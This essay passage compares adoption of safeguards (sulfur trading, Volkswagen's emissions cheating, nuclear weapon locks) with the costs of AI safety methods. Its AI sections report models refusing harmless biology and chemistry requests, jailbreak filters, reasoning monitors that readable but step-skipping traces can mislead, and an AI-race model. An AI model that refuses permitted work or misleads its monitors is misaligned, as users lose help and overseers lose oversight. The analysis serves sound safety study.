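At first, American rules let new plants meet the emissions limit by burning low-sulfur coal. In 1977 Congress changed the law, with support from environmental groups and from eastern producers of high-sulfur coal, who feared losing sales to western mines. The EPA's resulting rule, issued in 1979, made new coal plants remove 70% to 90% of the sulfur dioxide, however little sulfur their coal contained. A plant burning eastern coal that would otherwise release 8 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat could remove 90% and release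 0.8 pounds. A plant whose western coal would release only 0.8 pounds without any controls still had to remove 70% of that. The rule did not mention scrubbers, but in practice a plant needed one to comply.

For existing plants, Congress instead capped the industry's total emissions in 1990, at about half their 1980 level, and gave utilities *allowances*, each of which permits one ton of sulfur dioxide. A utility could install scrubbers, change its coal, or buy allowances from another that had cut more than it had to. Suppose two plants must each cut 1,000 tons, which costs the first $100 a ton and the second $600 a ton. Acting separately, they spend $700,000 in total. If the first cuts 2,000 tons and sells its spare allowances to the second, together they spend $200,000 for the same total reduction.

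Trading began in 1995 with the dirtiest plants. Power plants' sulfur dioxide emissions fell from 15.7 million tons in 1990 to 11.2 million in 2000 and about 5 million in 2010, although other rules and cheaper natural gas contributed to the later decline. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) reports that industry had forecast costs of up to $1,500 a ton. Allowances to emit one ton sold for about $75 in 1997 and $150 in 1999.

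That comparison overstates the error. An allowance price reflects the cost of the last ton removed, not the average, and $1,500 was the highest of the industry's early estimates. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, find that the program's total cost was not vastly different from the EPA's forecast. Part of the saving was luck, because railroad deregulation had made western low-sulfur coal cheaper to ship. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, consider this a substantial reason for the low cost. But engineers also did better than forecasters had assumed, with scrubbers typically removing about 95% of the sulfur dioxide instead of 80% to 85%.

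Patents give some idea of what prompted these improvements. *Control of SO2 emissions from power plants* finds that regulation, and the expectation of it, stimulated invention more than government research funding did. Popp (2001), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, shows that scrubber patents peaked before trading began, so a rule that effectively requires one device can still encourage invention. But the earlier inventions mainly made scrubbers cheaper to run, while those patented in the 1990s made them remove more pollution. A plant required to remove 90% of its SO2 had gained nothing by removing 95%, but once it could sell allowances, it could earn money from every extra ton it removed.

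Trading also had a serious flaw, because a ton of sulfur dioxide does more harm where more people breathe it. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018) describes a study by Chan and colleagues that compared actual emissions in 2002 with what each plant would have released without trading. Trading had moved pollution from the West to the more crowded East, which raised health damage by several billion dollars.

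### How accurate the forecasts were

Harrington and colleagues compared regulators' forecasts for 25 environmental and workplace rules with later studies of what happened. They counted a forecast as accurate if the outcome was within about 25% of it.

| What regulators forecast | Too high | Accurate | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Cost per unit of pollution removed | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
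| Amount of pollution removed | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) covered 28 rules and found that forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 and too low for three. Spending on one rule for coke ovens fell far short of the forecast, but mainly because many companies did not fully comply. For federal rules, forecasts of unit cost were too low about as often as they were too high. Overestimates were clearest for rules that used prices or trading, where regulators forecast too high a cost for seven out of eight.

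Some of the errors were large. Before one limit on a pesticide residue took effect, officials expected that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 cattle. Farmers found ways to protect their herds and destroyed three animals.

Industry forecasts have a worse record, though fewer researchers have checked them. A 1980 study of spending on pollution equipment found that the EPA's forecasts ranged from 26% too low to 156% too high, and that industry's overestimates were somewhat larger.

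Later studies find a smaller bias. Morgenstern reviewed 34 comparisons and found only a slight tendency to overestimate costs, and a similar tendency to overestimate benefits. Fraas and colleagues found that companies complied with ten of 13 EPA rules in ways the agency had not expected. *Ex Ante Costs versus Ex Post Costs of the Large Municipal Waste* finds errors in both directions under a single rule: equipment to control nitrogen oxides at waste incinerators usually cost less than the EPA had forecast, while equipment to control mercury tended to cost more.

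The worst underestimate in Morgenstern's review was for a rule requiring refiners to use more renewable fuel. In 2013 and 2014, compliance credit prices implied costs up to 1,400% above the EPA's forecast. Speculation inflated those prices, but even typical prices were well above the estimate. The agency had counted on advanced biofuels that companies were slow to develop. Technology forcing can fail this way when no firm is close to a solution, whereas carmakers in 1970 already had a working but fragile converter.

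These samples are all small and include only rules that left usable data. They suggest that a regulator's estimate of total cost is more likely to be too high than too low, but they don't justify cutting every forecast by a fixed percentage.

### A car built to pass the test

A firm that only has to pass a test may find it cheaper to pass without reducing pollution. From 2009 Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognized the official emissions test from clues such as speed, running time and a steering wheel that didn't move. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and turned them down on the road. This saved fuel or cleaning fluid and reduced wear on parts, so drivers had no reason to complain.

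In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on the road with portable instruments. The group hoped to show Europeans how clean the diesels sold in America were. But a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Passat 5 to 20 times. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and issued a recall, but California's regulators found that the repaired cars still polluted too much. The company admitted cheating in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its next models.

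About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, nearly 600,000 of them in the United States. In 2016 Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion, mostly to buy back or repair American cars. The next year it pleaded guilty to criminal charges and paid another $4.3 billion in penalties. Two employees went to prison in the United States, and in 2025 a German court convicted four former managers. The scandal has cost the company more than €30 billion.

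Even losses as large as Volkswagen's might not deter every company. If honest controls would have cost $300 a car, Volkswagen would have saved $3.3 billion on 11 million cars by cheating, roughly a tenth of what it eventually lost. On those terms, cheating would be profitable if the chance of getting caught was below about 10%. Regulators had seen this kind of cheating before. In 1998 seven makers of truck engines agreed to a settlement worth about $1 billion over software that weakened pollution controls on the highway. Yet the EPA still relied mainly on a laboratory test that every carmaker knew in advance. Since 2017 the European Union has also required tests on the road.

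### Rules that a later government can undo

The market for sulfur allowances lasted less than two decades. In 2005 the price briefly passed $1,500 as utilities prepared for a stricter cap. In 2008 a court struck down the rule setting that cap, partly because trading between states could not guarantee that each state stopped polluting its neighbors. The replacement rules pushed the price of the old allowances below a dollar by 2012. A utility that had cut emissions early so it could sell allowances later lost most of the money it had expected to earn.

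The federal government has since withdrawn or weakened other limits. In June 2025 Congress revoked California's permission to enforce its own stricter rules for new cars and trucks, and in July it reduced the fines for missing federal fuel-economy standards to zero. In February 2026 the EPA repealed its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, along with the vehicle limits based on it. States and environmental groups sued. Issues in Science and Technology (2026) reports that the EPA also adopted weaker limits for waste incinerators than it had proposed in 2024, without estimating the health benefits that would be lost.

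The February repeal left in place the older limits on smog-forming exhaust. Carmakers would save relatively little if those limits disappeared, because they paid to develop converters long ago and other large markets also require converters. The repealed greenhouse gas limits still required them to spend heavily on new models. A rule is therefore most vulnerable to repeal before firms have made the investment it requires, and a company that expects a repeal has a reason to delay that investment.

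### When to set a limit instead of naming a device

A performance standard is the better choice if regulators can measure the harm itself, often and in ordinary use, and if the cheapest way to reduce it differs from firm to firm. It is especially useful while the technology is still changing, because a device named in a rule may soon be out of date. If the harm is a rare accident, as with tankers, regulators who judge by results cannot tell a safe firm from a lucky one in time to prevent a disaster. It is then easier to enforce a rule that requires a visible device or a design that an examiner has approved.

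The test should vary, and someone other than the manufacturer should run it on products already in customers' hands. The penalty should rise with the size of the shortfall, so that the government can impose it without closing the industry. If firms say a limit is impossible to meet, the regulator should look for a small competitor or an outside supplier that would gain by proving them wrong. If even those firms have nothing close to a working prototype, it is safer to pay for trials before setting a deadline.

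## Checking that an installed safeguard is used: locks on nuclear weapons

An instrument in a car's exhaust can show whether its catalytic converter is working, but nobody outside a missile base can see whether the lock on a nuclear missile has a secret code or one that the whole crew knows. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, but some of those weapons still had none in 1974. Missiles in the United States had locks, but the evidence suggests that for years the code was eight zeros.

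The competition in this case was military rather than commercial. The United States was competing with the Soviet Union, and the Army, Navy and Air Force were competing with one another for nuclear missions and the budgets that came with them. The drawback of locks that the services feared most was lost readiness. Weapon designers use the phrase "always/never" for their goal that a weapon must always work when the president orders its use, and never otherwise. Commanders who expected only minutes of warning before a war cared more about "always", and they saw any device that could stop a weapon from firing as a danger in itself.

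### Locks and accident devices

A *permissive action link* is a coded lock. According to War on the Rocks, someone must enter the correct code before the warhead arms. The lock is meant to prevent unauthorized use by people such as a thief, an ally or an officer acting without orders. Other devices prevent a weapon from detonating in a fire or a plane crash, and a weapon can have either protection without the other.

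| | Coded locks | Devices against accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Use without authority | Fire, crash or lightning |
| Technology ready | About 1960 | 1972 |
| Work largely complete | 1976 (Europe), 1977 (Minuteman missiles) | 1990 (weapons on alert) |

### A sentry with a carbine

By 1960 the United States had placed nuclear weapons with the forces of its European NATO allies, though American law required it to keep custody of them. Late that year, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured 15 sites in eight countries. They saw allied planes on the runway, carrying usable nuclear bombs, with foreign pilots in the cockpits. The only sign of American control was a young sentry with a carbine. Chet Holifield, the committee's chairman, called this "just a token custody on our part" in a closed hearing (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962). He feared sabotage, or a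 colonels' revolt in an unstable country.

A scientist on the tour suggested an electronic lock, and the weapons laboratories soon had a prototype. The military saw no need for it. A State Department summary of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's position in 1961 said that "all is well with the atomic stockpile program" (quoted in an article by the journalist Eric Schlosser, republished by Common Dreams, 2014). One laboratory official remembered officers telling him that he had an interesting solution but they had no problem for it to solve.

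Kennedy's administration stopped sending warheads to allied forces in January 1961, when about 500 were in place. According to the National Security Archive, it resumed only once it had plans for locks. But in the official record of a *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962), the deputy defense secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, explained that about 1,000 more warheads would go to Europe before anyone installed locks. The United States had already sold its allies the planes and missiles and felt bound to supply the warheads.

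### Kennedy's order and what it cost

Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, priced five programs for locking nuclear weapons in a memo attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). Locks for the missiles in Turkey and Italy and for allied aircraft on alert would cost about $3 million. Covering every weapon assigned to allied forces would cost about $10 million, or roughly $6,500 for each of the 1,580 warheads due to be in place that July. The widest program, which also covered American forces committed to NATO, would cost $23.4 million and take until August 1964. Kennedy chose it on 6 June 1962.

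Wiesner thought the locks were simple enough not to make the weapons less reliable, but a locked weapon would be useless if the code never arrived. He pointed out that any level of command could hold the code, and that in an emergency headquarters could release it to the American officer guarding the weapon. The weapon would then be as ready as if it had no lock. This flexibility made the order easier for the military to accept, but it also meant that a lock could be installed without restraining anyone.

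General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the Joint Committee that September that locks were useful where an ally might seize a weapon, but he objected to hurrying them onto weapons that only Americans could reach. He warned that communications would be "tenuous" in a nuclear war, and that the loss of one headquarters could leave American troops with weapons they could not fire. His concern about communications had some basis, since the committee had found a base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris. The committee had pressed for locks, but it too thought that Kennedy's order went further than necessary.

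*Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin 2004) explains that the generals accepted locks because they could then move short-range weapons closer to the front without fear that Soviet troops would capture and use them. In the adoption formula, this is an operating gain, g. Moving the weapons forward also offset some of the added safety, much as longer trains did after railroads adopted air brakes. If a lock makes the misuse of any one weapon 80% less likely, but commanders then put five times as many weapons within reach, the total risk is about the same as before.

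The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (March 1963) gave the locks top priority. Yet in 1974, ten years after Wiesner's target date, the defense secretary learned during a quarrel between two NATO members that many short-range weapons still had no locks. Some of these weapons were in Greece or Turkey, according to Bellovin. Local commanders had shown an interest in taking them. The Pentagon needed two more years to install the remaining locks. Even in 1981, about half of the locks in Europe were mechanical combination locks, which Wiesner had proposed as a stopgap for weapons that were hard to modify.

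### Eight zeros

The Air Force keeps its long-range Minuteman missiles in underground silos in the United States, and two-person crews control them from launch centers nearby. Bruce Blair served on one of these crews in the early 1970s and later became a researcher at Princeton. In a 2004 article preserved in io-port's blog post *CDI.ORG is now owned by a domain squatter* (2013), he says that the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's bombers and long-range missiles, set the locks to all zeros because it worried more about delaying a wartime launch than about an unauthorized one. According to Blair, crews followed a checklist that included making sure nobody had dialed in any other digit. He says that when he told Robert McNamara, defense secretary for most of the 1960s, McNamara asked who had authorized that.

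After new press reports in 2013, the House Armed Services Committee asked the Air Force whether the launch code for Minuteman missiles had ever been eight zeros. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) quotes the reply: "A code consisting of eight zeros has never been used to enable" a Minuteman.

Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own documents. A 1973 manual says that the switches on the lock panel will normally be set to 00000000, and its launch checklist has no step for entering anything else. The March 1978 revision is the first in the series to tell crews to enter an unlock code. SAC's official history for 1977 explains that SAC had to remove the code from the launch centers and install new panels that would work only after the crew received a code with the launch order.

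The Air Force's denial might be literally true if it regarded the zeros as a resting position and not as a code. Either way, the crew needed nothing from outside to unlock the missiles. The SAC history is the best evidence for this, because SAC wrote it decades before the dispute began. It does not give the digits, which Schlosser got from other sources. The Candler Blog's *The Truths Behind ‘Dr. Strangelove’* (2014) quotes him as saying that more than one of them told him the code was the same throughout the Minuteman force.

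Even with the codes set to zeros, one officer could not start a war alone. HuffPost cites the Air Force's museum, which notes that a launch also required two people to turn keys together, and verified orders kept in safes. But those barriers depended largely on crew members watching each other, and Blair says that crew members often slept on duty, against the rules. An inspector who counted locks would have found one in every launch center, just as the official emissions test found clean exhaust from Volkswagen's diesels.

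SAC changed the code to save money. It wanted fewer crews, which meant each would be on duty more often, so it decided to let one crew member sleep during a shift. This was safe only if the other member could not launch alone. The lock had been a nuisance for 15 years, but it became worth having once it allowed SAC to employ fewer people. According to Air Force Global Strike Command, the National Security Agency and U.S. Strategic Command now supply the codes.

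### What 23 fires could prove

In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and its two hydrogen bombs fell to the ground. Schlosser told Hertsgaard in *Q&A* that a single safety switch had prevented one of them from detonating. A former engineer at Sandia, the government laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, knew of about 30 other incidents in which the same type of switch had moved by accident.

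Eric Schlosser counts at least 1,200 nuclear weapons involved in significant accidents between 1950 and 1968. The Pentagon's list of the most serious accidents has 32 entries. Schlosser says the list contains errors and omits important events (*Interview with Eric Schlosser*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023).

Before 1968, designers usually put the chance of an accidental detonation at one in a million. Bill Stevens, the first head of Sandia's nuclear safety department, noticed that nobody had said what the figure applied to. If it meant one in a million per weapon, a stockpile of 10,000 weapons carried a risk of about 1%. There was also little evidence for the figure. Accidents had exposed 23 weapons directly to fire, and none had detonated. By the rule of thumb used earlier for the 1925 lead study, the true rate of detonation in a fire could still have been as high as 3 in 23, or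 13%.

In January 1968 another B-52 crashed near an American base in Greenland and scattered plutonium over the ice. The government then set firmer limits on the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation, at one in a billion over a warhead's life in normal conditions and one in a million in each accident. At the second limit, even 1,200 accidents would carry a total risk of about 0.1%.

No laboratory could stage a million plane crashes, so Stevens wanted parts that would fail predictably. In principle, the weapon should not respond to any signal that an accident might produce, barriers should keep stray electricity out, and an essential part should fail before the barriers do. By 1972, Sandia had designs that did this.

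### Peurifoy's sixteen years

Bob Peurifoy took charge of weapon development at Sandia in September 1973 and read the accident reports. They "scared the hell out of me," he recalled. He claimed only that nobody could any longer presume the older weapons were safe, not that they were unsafe. He wanted the military to retrofit or retire them.

Sandia's managers were the first to resist. They argued that a retrofit would imply the laboratory had been wrong, that new weapons would soon replace the old ones, and that the money should go to research. In 1974, Peurifoy's superior, Glenn Fowler, then sent the recommendations to Washington in a letter. According to Peurifoy, the letter caused an uproar because officials could no longer say they had not known. The Pentagon replied that the size of the problem was "not readily apparent", and the government commissioned more studies.

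From 1975 Sandia's engineers showed visitors circuit boards they had burned in tests. Heat could turn a board's insulation into a conductor, so a fire might create unintended electrical paths. By 1990 the engineers had briefed some 5,000 people, roughly a third of them from outside the laboratory. The Pentagon agreed in 1979 to schedule some retrofits, provided that the money did not come from new weapons. Work on the Mark 28, then one of the most common bombs, began in 1984 and stopped a year later when the money ran out.

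Peurifoy estimated that a retrofit would cost about $100,000 per weapon. The White House budget office estimated $360 million for the two most common Air Force bombs, enough to retrofit 3,600 of them at Peurifoy's figure. That $360 million was less than 4% of what the Air Force was planning in 1979 to spend on putting cruise missiles on its B-52s, which was at least $10 billion.

In September 1980, a B-52 carrying nuclear missiles caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota. The wind happened to blow the flames away from the weapons. The director of another weapons laboratory later told senators that the accident could have been worse than Chernobyl if the flames had reached them, presumably because the fire might have spread plutonium. Yet in 1988, Strategic Air Command was still loading its alert bombers with about 1,000 missiles that carried one of the older warheads.

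The warnings led to action once they reached people who would be held responsible for a disaster. In 1989 Senator John Glenn visited Sandia, heard Peurifoy's briefing and raised the problem with the energy secretary, James Watkins, who had never heard of it. Watkins took it to the defense secretary, Dick Cheney. In May 1990 Congress held hearings and the *Washington Post* ran a series of articles. Cheney took the missiles off alert in June and made the decision permanent in December. Stevens called the missiles the last deficient weapons in operational service.

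### Why new weapons were easy and old ones were not

While this campaign dragged on, the same devices were added to new weapons with little argument. The first bombs designed with them entered service in 1976, only two years after Fowler's letter. Peurifoy recorded that the Air Force supported the devices as long as they did not require changes to existing aircraft, extra work for crews or Air Force money. A new weapon could meet all three conditions because a civilian agency paid for it and crews had to learn to handle it anyway.

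Peurifoy also refused to sign for any new weapon that lacked the devices, and no new weapon could enter the stockpile without his signature. He had no such power over weapons that the services already held. Retrofitting also took working weapons out of service for a while, and approving a retrofit meant admitting that they might have been dangerous all along.

Secrecy made this harder. Peurifoy had designed weapons for years without access to many of the accident reports, and in the mid-1970s he found that the armed services had stopped telling him about new accidents. The historian Alex Wellerstein, on his blog Restricted Data (2014), credits Schlosser with tracing the contradictory official accounts to the distance between the engineers responsible for safety and the Air Force officers who handled the weapons. Blair (2014), reviewing Schlosser's book *Command and Control*, adds that even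 presidents and defense secretaries were often unaware of the dangers.

### Where the military was right

Some safety devices did make weapons less reliable. Batteries in early locks ran down without warning, leaving crews unable to unlock the weapons. In the 1960s a safety mechanism in a submarine missile warhead proved so faulty that the Navy had almost no confidence the warhead would work. The laboratory that designed it spent four years trying to repair it, but the Navy eventually had to replace every one. The country relied on those submarines to deter an attack, so the failure was serious and gave officers good reason to distrust later safety devices.

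The Air Force could also say that accidents had become much rarer. Of the 32 serious accidents on the official list, 31 happened by 1968, the year SAC stopped keeping armed bombers in the air around the clock. By the late 1980s the Air Force had improved its fire precautions and expected to retire the remaining older weapons soon. This was a reasonable argument for repairing the most exposed weapons first, but a poor one for keeping them on alert bombers, since taking them off required little sacrifice and would have removed most of the danger from a fire like the one at Grand Forks.

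Nobody can show that the new devices have prevented a nuclear explosion, because no weapon, with or without them, has produced one by accident. The case for them rests on tests of burned and crushed components and on their low cost compared with the harm such an explosion would cause.

### Whether to give a rival the lock

The United States had a selfish reason to want good locks on Soviet weapons, because an unauthorized Soviet launch would have killed Americans. Bellovin reports that the United States offered the Soviet Union the technology in 1971. The Soviets declined because they preferred to have people watch one another, and they divided control among the military, the KGB and a political officer. China asked for the technology in the 1990s.

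The main argument against sharing locks is that they may help a rival spread its weapons more widely or keep them at higher readiness, as they did for American commanders. Details of a lock could also reveal something about the supplier's own weapons. The recipient may also distrust a foreign lock. In 2007 the *New York Times* reported that the United States had helped Pakistan guard its arsenal but had withheld its locks for legal reasons, and that Pakistani officials suspected an American device might contain a hidden off switch.

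A government can provide much of the benefit without handing over any hardware. It can tell its rivals that it locks its weapons, explain what the locks are for and describe the mistakes it made in managing them. Each rival can then build its own version, which it is more likely to trust than a foreign one. This works less well for a country that lacks the engineers to build a good lock, and such a country may need one most.

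### Signs that a safeguard exists in name only

An official who has ordered a safeguard should be suspicious if

- the people it is meant to restrain hold the code, or can turn it off without anyone else knowing;
- the operating instructions would read the same if it did not exist;
- progress reports count devices ordered or installed, but not tests in which a device stopped someone;
- a stopgap is still in use years after its replacement was due;
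- the organization that finds it inconvenient keeps the only records of its failures.

The most direct check is for outsiders to choose a site at random and ask its staff to attempt, under safe conditions, what the safeguard should prevent. The inspectors should read the checklist that staff use as well as the policy, talk to junior staff, and report to someone who does not command the site. They should also ask what the operator gains by leaving the safeguard on. If the operator gains nothing, the inspectors should expect the safeguard to lapse and should return often.

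Whoever approves a safer new design should at the same time set a date for retrofitting or retiring the equipment already in service, and pay for that work from a budget that cannot be spent on new equipment. Otherwise, as the old equipment gets closer to retirement, it becomes easier each year to argue that a retrofit is no longer worth the money.

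## Comparing costly alignment methods with these devices

A coded lock for a nuclear weapon in Europe cost about $6,500, yet installing the locks took 14 years. Price alone is thus a poor guide to whether a safeguard will spread. The earlier cases suggest six questions to ask about any method of making an AI system safer:

- How large is the cost premium, and does it take the form of money, delay or lost performance?
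- Does the premium fall with use, as it did for airbags?
- Who suffers without the method? Car buyers could pay to protect themselves, but people downwind of a power plant could not.
- Does the harm show up in small accidents before a large one? Couplers maimed brakemen every week, while airliner fuel tanks exploded about once in four years.
- Does the safer version also work better? Railroads gained from automatic couplers, but utilities gained nothing from scrubbers.
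- Can outsiders check it? An inspector can see a second hull but not the code in a lock.

### Ability lost in safety training

Most recent measurements concern reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests, then tested it on mathematics and science questions.

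| Safety examples used | Harmful answers to harmful questions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| Short, fixed refusals | 0.8% | 32.5% |
| Refusals with long reasoning | 30.8% | 56.3% |

One of the three accuracy tests has only 30 questions, so the averages are rough. But on a 500-question test, the short refusals cut accuracy from 91.6% to 48.8%, far too large a drop to be due to chance.

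Much of the loss seems to come from training a model on text unlike its own. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, found that training a smaller model on short refusals cut its accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%. When the model first rephrased the same examples in its own words, accuracy fell only to 48.7%, and the share of safe answers was 96.3%, compared with 99.5% without rephrasing. With another set of examples, however, rephrasing recovered only 3.4 points of accuracy.

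By November 2026 the loss of accuracy had nearly disappeared in some tests. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on safety and reasoning problems together. Whenever a safety adjustment would undo a reasoning adjustment, they removed the conflicting part. A 14-billion-parameter model's average safety score rose from 65.8 to 94.3, and its general score from 73.4 to 73.8. This comparison favors the retrained model, because the original did not get the extra training on reasoning problems.

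However, the method raised the share of harmless requests that a 7-billion-parameter model refused from 4.7% to 47.7%. Adding harmless requests to the training data reduced this to 22.3%. The test requests sounded dangerous, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals, but a nurse asking about overdoses might see many.

### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Written reasoning gives developers a chance to notice that a model is planning something it should not. But training that rewards only correct answers does nothing to keep that reasoning readable. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper on a Chinese reasoning model, reports that a smaller model started to mix languages. Rewarding the smaller model for using one language left its performance about the same in mathematics and slightly worse in coding.

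Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, measured the loss of accuracy more fully. They cut off a model's reasoning partway, gave the first part to three other models, and rewarded the original model when the others reached the same answer. This made the reasoning easier to follow but reduced accuracy by 3.2 points in one model and 2.2 in another. Separate training on correct answers raised both models above their original accuracy. They were still 1 to 1.5 points less accurate than models trained for correctness alone, and that is the fairer comparison for a developer deciding how to use its training budget.

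Some loss of performance may be unavoidable. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proves that any fixed limit on how far a model may drift from human language limits the reward it can earn. However, the paper's measure of drift includes both the reasoning and the final answers, so a model that wrote perfect English would still count as having drifted if it were more certain of the right answer than people are. The theorem does not establish how much reward is lost under a given limit, and the paper's experiments, on three small models, do not test the theorem. In those experiments, two of the models became harder to follow, even for copies of themselves from other training runs, when they had to learn new skills by trial and error.

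This premium could grow if developers adopt models that reason in internal numbers instead of words, which saves time and computing. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes such models. If they catch on, a developer that insists on written reasoning will have a slower and more expensive product. Even readable text can mislead a monitor. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a reasoning trace may look coherent while skipping steps that only a stronger model could fill in.

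### Filters that became cheaper

The best-documented fall in an AI safety premium comes from Anthropic's filters, which screen conversations with its Claude models for help with weapons. They are meant to stop *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a model into giving help it would normally refuse. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. But it added 23.7% to computing costs and made Claude refuse another 0.38% of harmless requests. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), these drawbacks limited how widely Anthropic could use this version.

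Engineers then tried a filter that read each question and answer together. It halved successful attacks but needed 50% more computation. To reduce this, they ran a quick check on every exchange and a thorough check only on suspicious ones. The quick check uses signals the model has already computed while writing its answer, so it needs almost no extra computation. The final system adds about 1% to computation and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests. In 1,700 hours of attempts to break it, testers found one serious weakness. Redesign did more than volume to reduce the overhead, as it did with airbag sensors.

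The first version's premium was well above the 10% that Leike thought might be prohibitive, and the new one is far below it. But an average over all users doesn't show the burden on specialists. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the earlier filter wrongly flagged 1.5% of easier chemistry questions and 26% of graduate-level ones. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested several Claude models on biological sequences. Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 38% of the harmless ones and Opus 4.8 with 7%, although they refused similar shares of the toxins (83% and 76%). So the burden on a biologist depends heavily on how well the model can tell harmless sequences from toxins.

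### Taking hacking lessons out of Kimi

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run. A filter on Moonshot's servers cannot cover copies run elsewhere, so the company removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training instead. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the company's test, in which the model gets a program's source code and a hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and must take control of the program within three attempts. A version trained with the material succeeded on 90.5% of tasks, and the released version on 81%.

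The failure rate therefore doubled, but the released model is still a capable hacker. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's predecessor, K3, scored only 33.3%. A rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%, so Moonshot gave up a lead in hacking. Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid extending what freely available models could do, and it met that aim.

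Any loss of performance is harder to judge. Neither Constantin nor Maier gives scores with and without the method for ordinary programming, which uses many of the same skills. The released model scored 65.7% on a general coding test, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, so any loss was not crippling. Outsiders can test the released model but not the version Moonshot kept to itself.

### The six questions answered

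| | Safety training | Readable reasoning | Filters | Removing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premium | From nothing to 39 points of accuracy, plus needless refusals | Up to about 3 points of accuracy, plus slower answers | About 1% more computing, more for specialists | Unknown outside hacking |
| Falling? | Yes, through better methods | Unclear, and could rise | Yes, through redesign | Too early to say |
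| Who suffers without it | Users and outsiders | Potentially everyone | Outsiders | Outsiders |
| Small accidents first? | Usually | Not reliably | For fraud, but perhaps not for biological weapons | Usually |
| Works better too? | Sometimes | Sometimes, since users can check answers | No | No |
| Can outsiders check? | Partly, by testing | Only if the developer shows the reasoning | Yes, by attacking it | Partly, by testing |

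Outsiders' access varies considerably between developers. In September, *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Anthropic could return a model's raw reasoning to customers, OpenAI gave only summaries, and Google showed full reasoning in its own console but did not send it to customers' software. Open weights make it easier for outsiders to examine a model. American and British government testers examined Kimi K3, and NIST reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

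All four methods exist, so developers can measure their cost and work to lower it. But nobody yet has a reliable way to verify that a system more capable than its examiners has the goals it appears to have. The cost of such a method is unknown, and we can't infer it from the 1% premium for a filter. Every device in the historical table had at least a patent or a working prototype when the argument over its adoption began. A strict rule can push firms to search for a missing method, but this can fail when nobody is close to finding one, as happened with the renewable-fuel rule.

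### A race with numbers

Even a small premium can matter if a rival wins by refusing to pay it. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates their assumptions. Each of n teams has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ. It chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (no risk). The first team to build the AI is the one with the highest score:

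score = c − s

The AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level. In a disaster everyone gets 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and everyone else gets 1 − e, where e is *enmity*, or how much a team minds a rival's success.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, both know this, and e is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, its score is 0.2. The other team can then win with any safety level below 0.4, which is worth almost 0.4 to it. Losing is worth only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it cuts safety and wins. If the leader chooses 0.4 instead, the other team would have to go below 0.2 to win. Winning would then be worth less than 0.2 to it, and losing is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it has no reason to try. The highest safety level at which the leader still wins is therefore 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

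In general, the safety level of the winning team depends on what the teams know (and is never above 1):

- If they know everyone's capability, s = (the leader's margin over the next team) ÷ e.
- If each knows only its own, s = c ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × e).
- If they know nobody's, not even their own, s = μ ÷ (n × e).

With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the average chance of disaster is as follows.

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
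|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More rivals make the race more dangerous in every row. When teams have full knowledge, this is because the best two are likely to be more closely matched. Ignorance helps because a team that does not know where it stands cannot tell whether cutting corners would win. But two ignorant teams would still face a 50% chance of disaster if e were 1.

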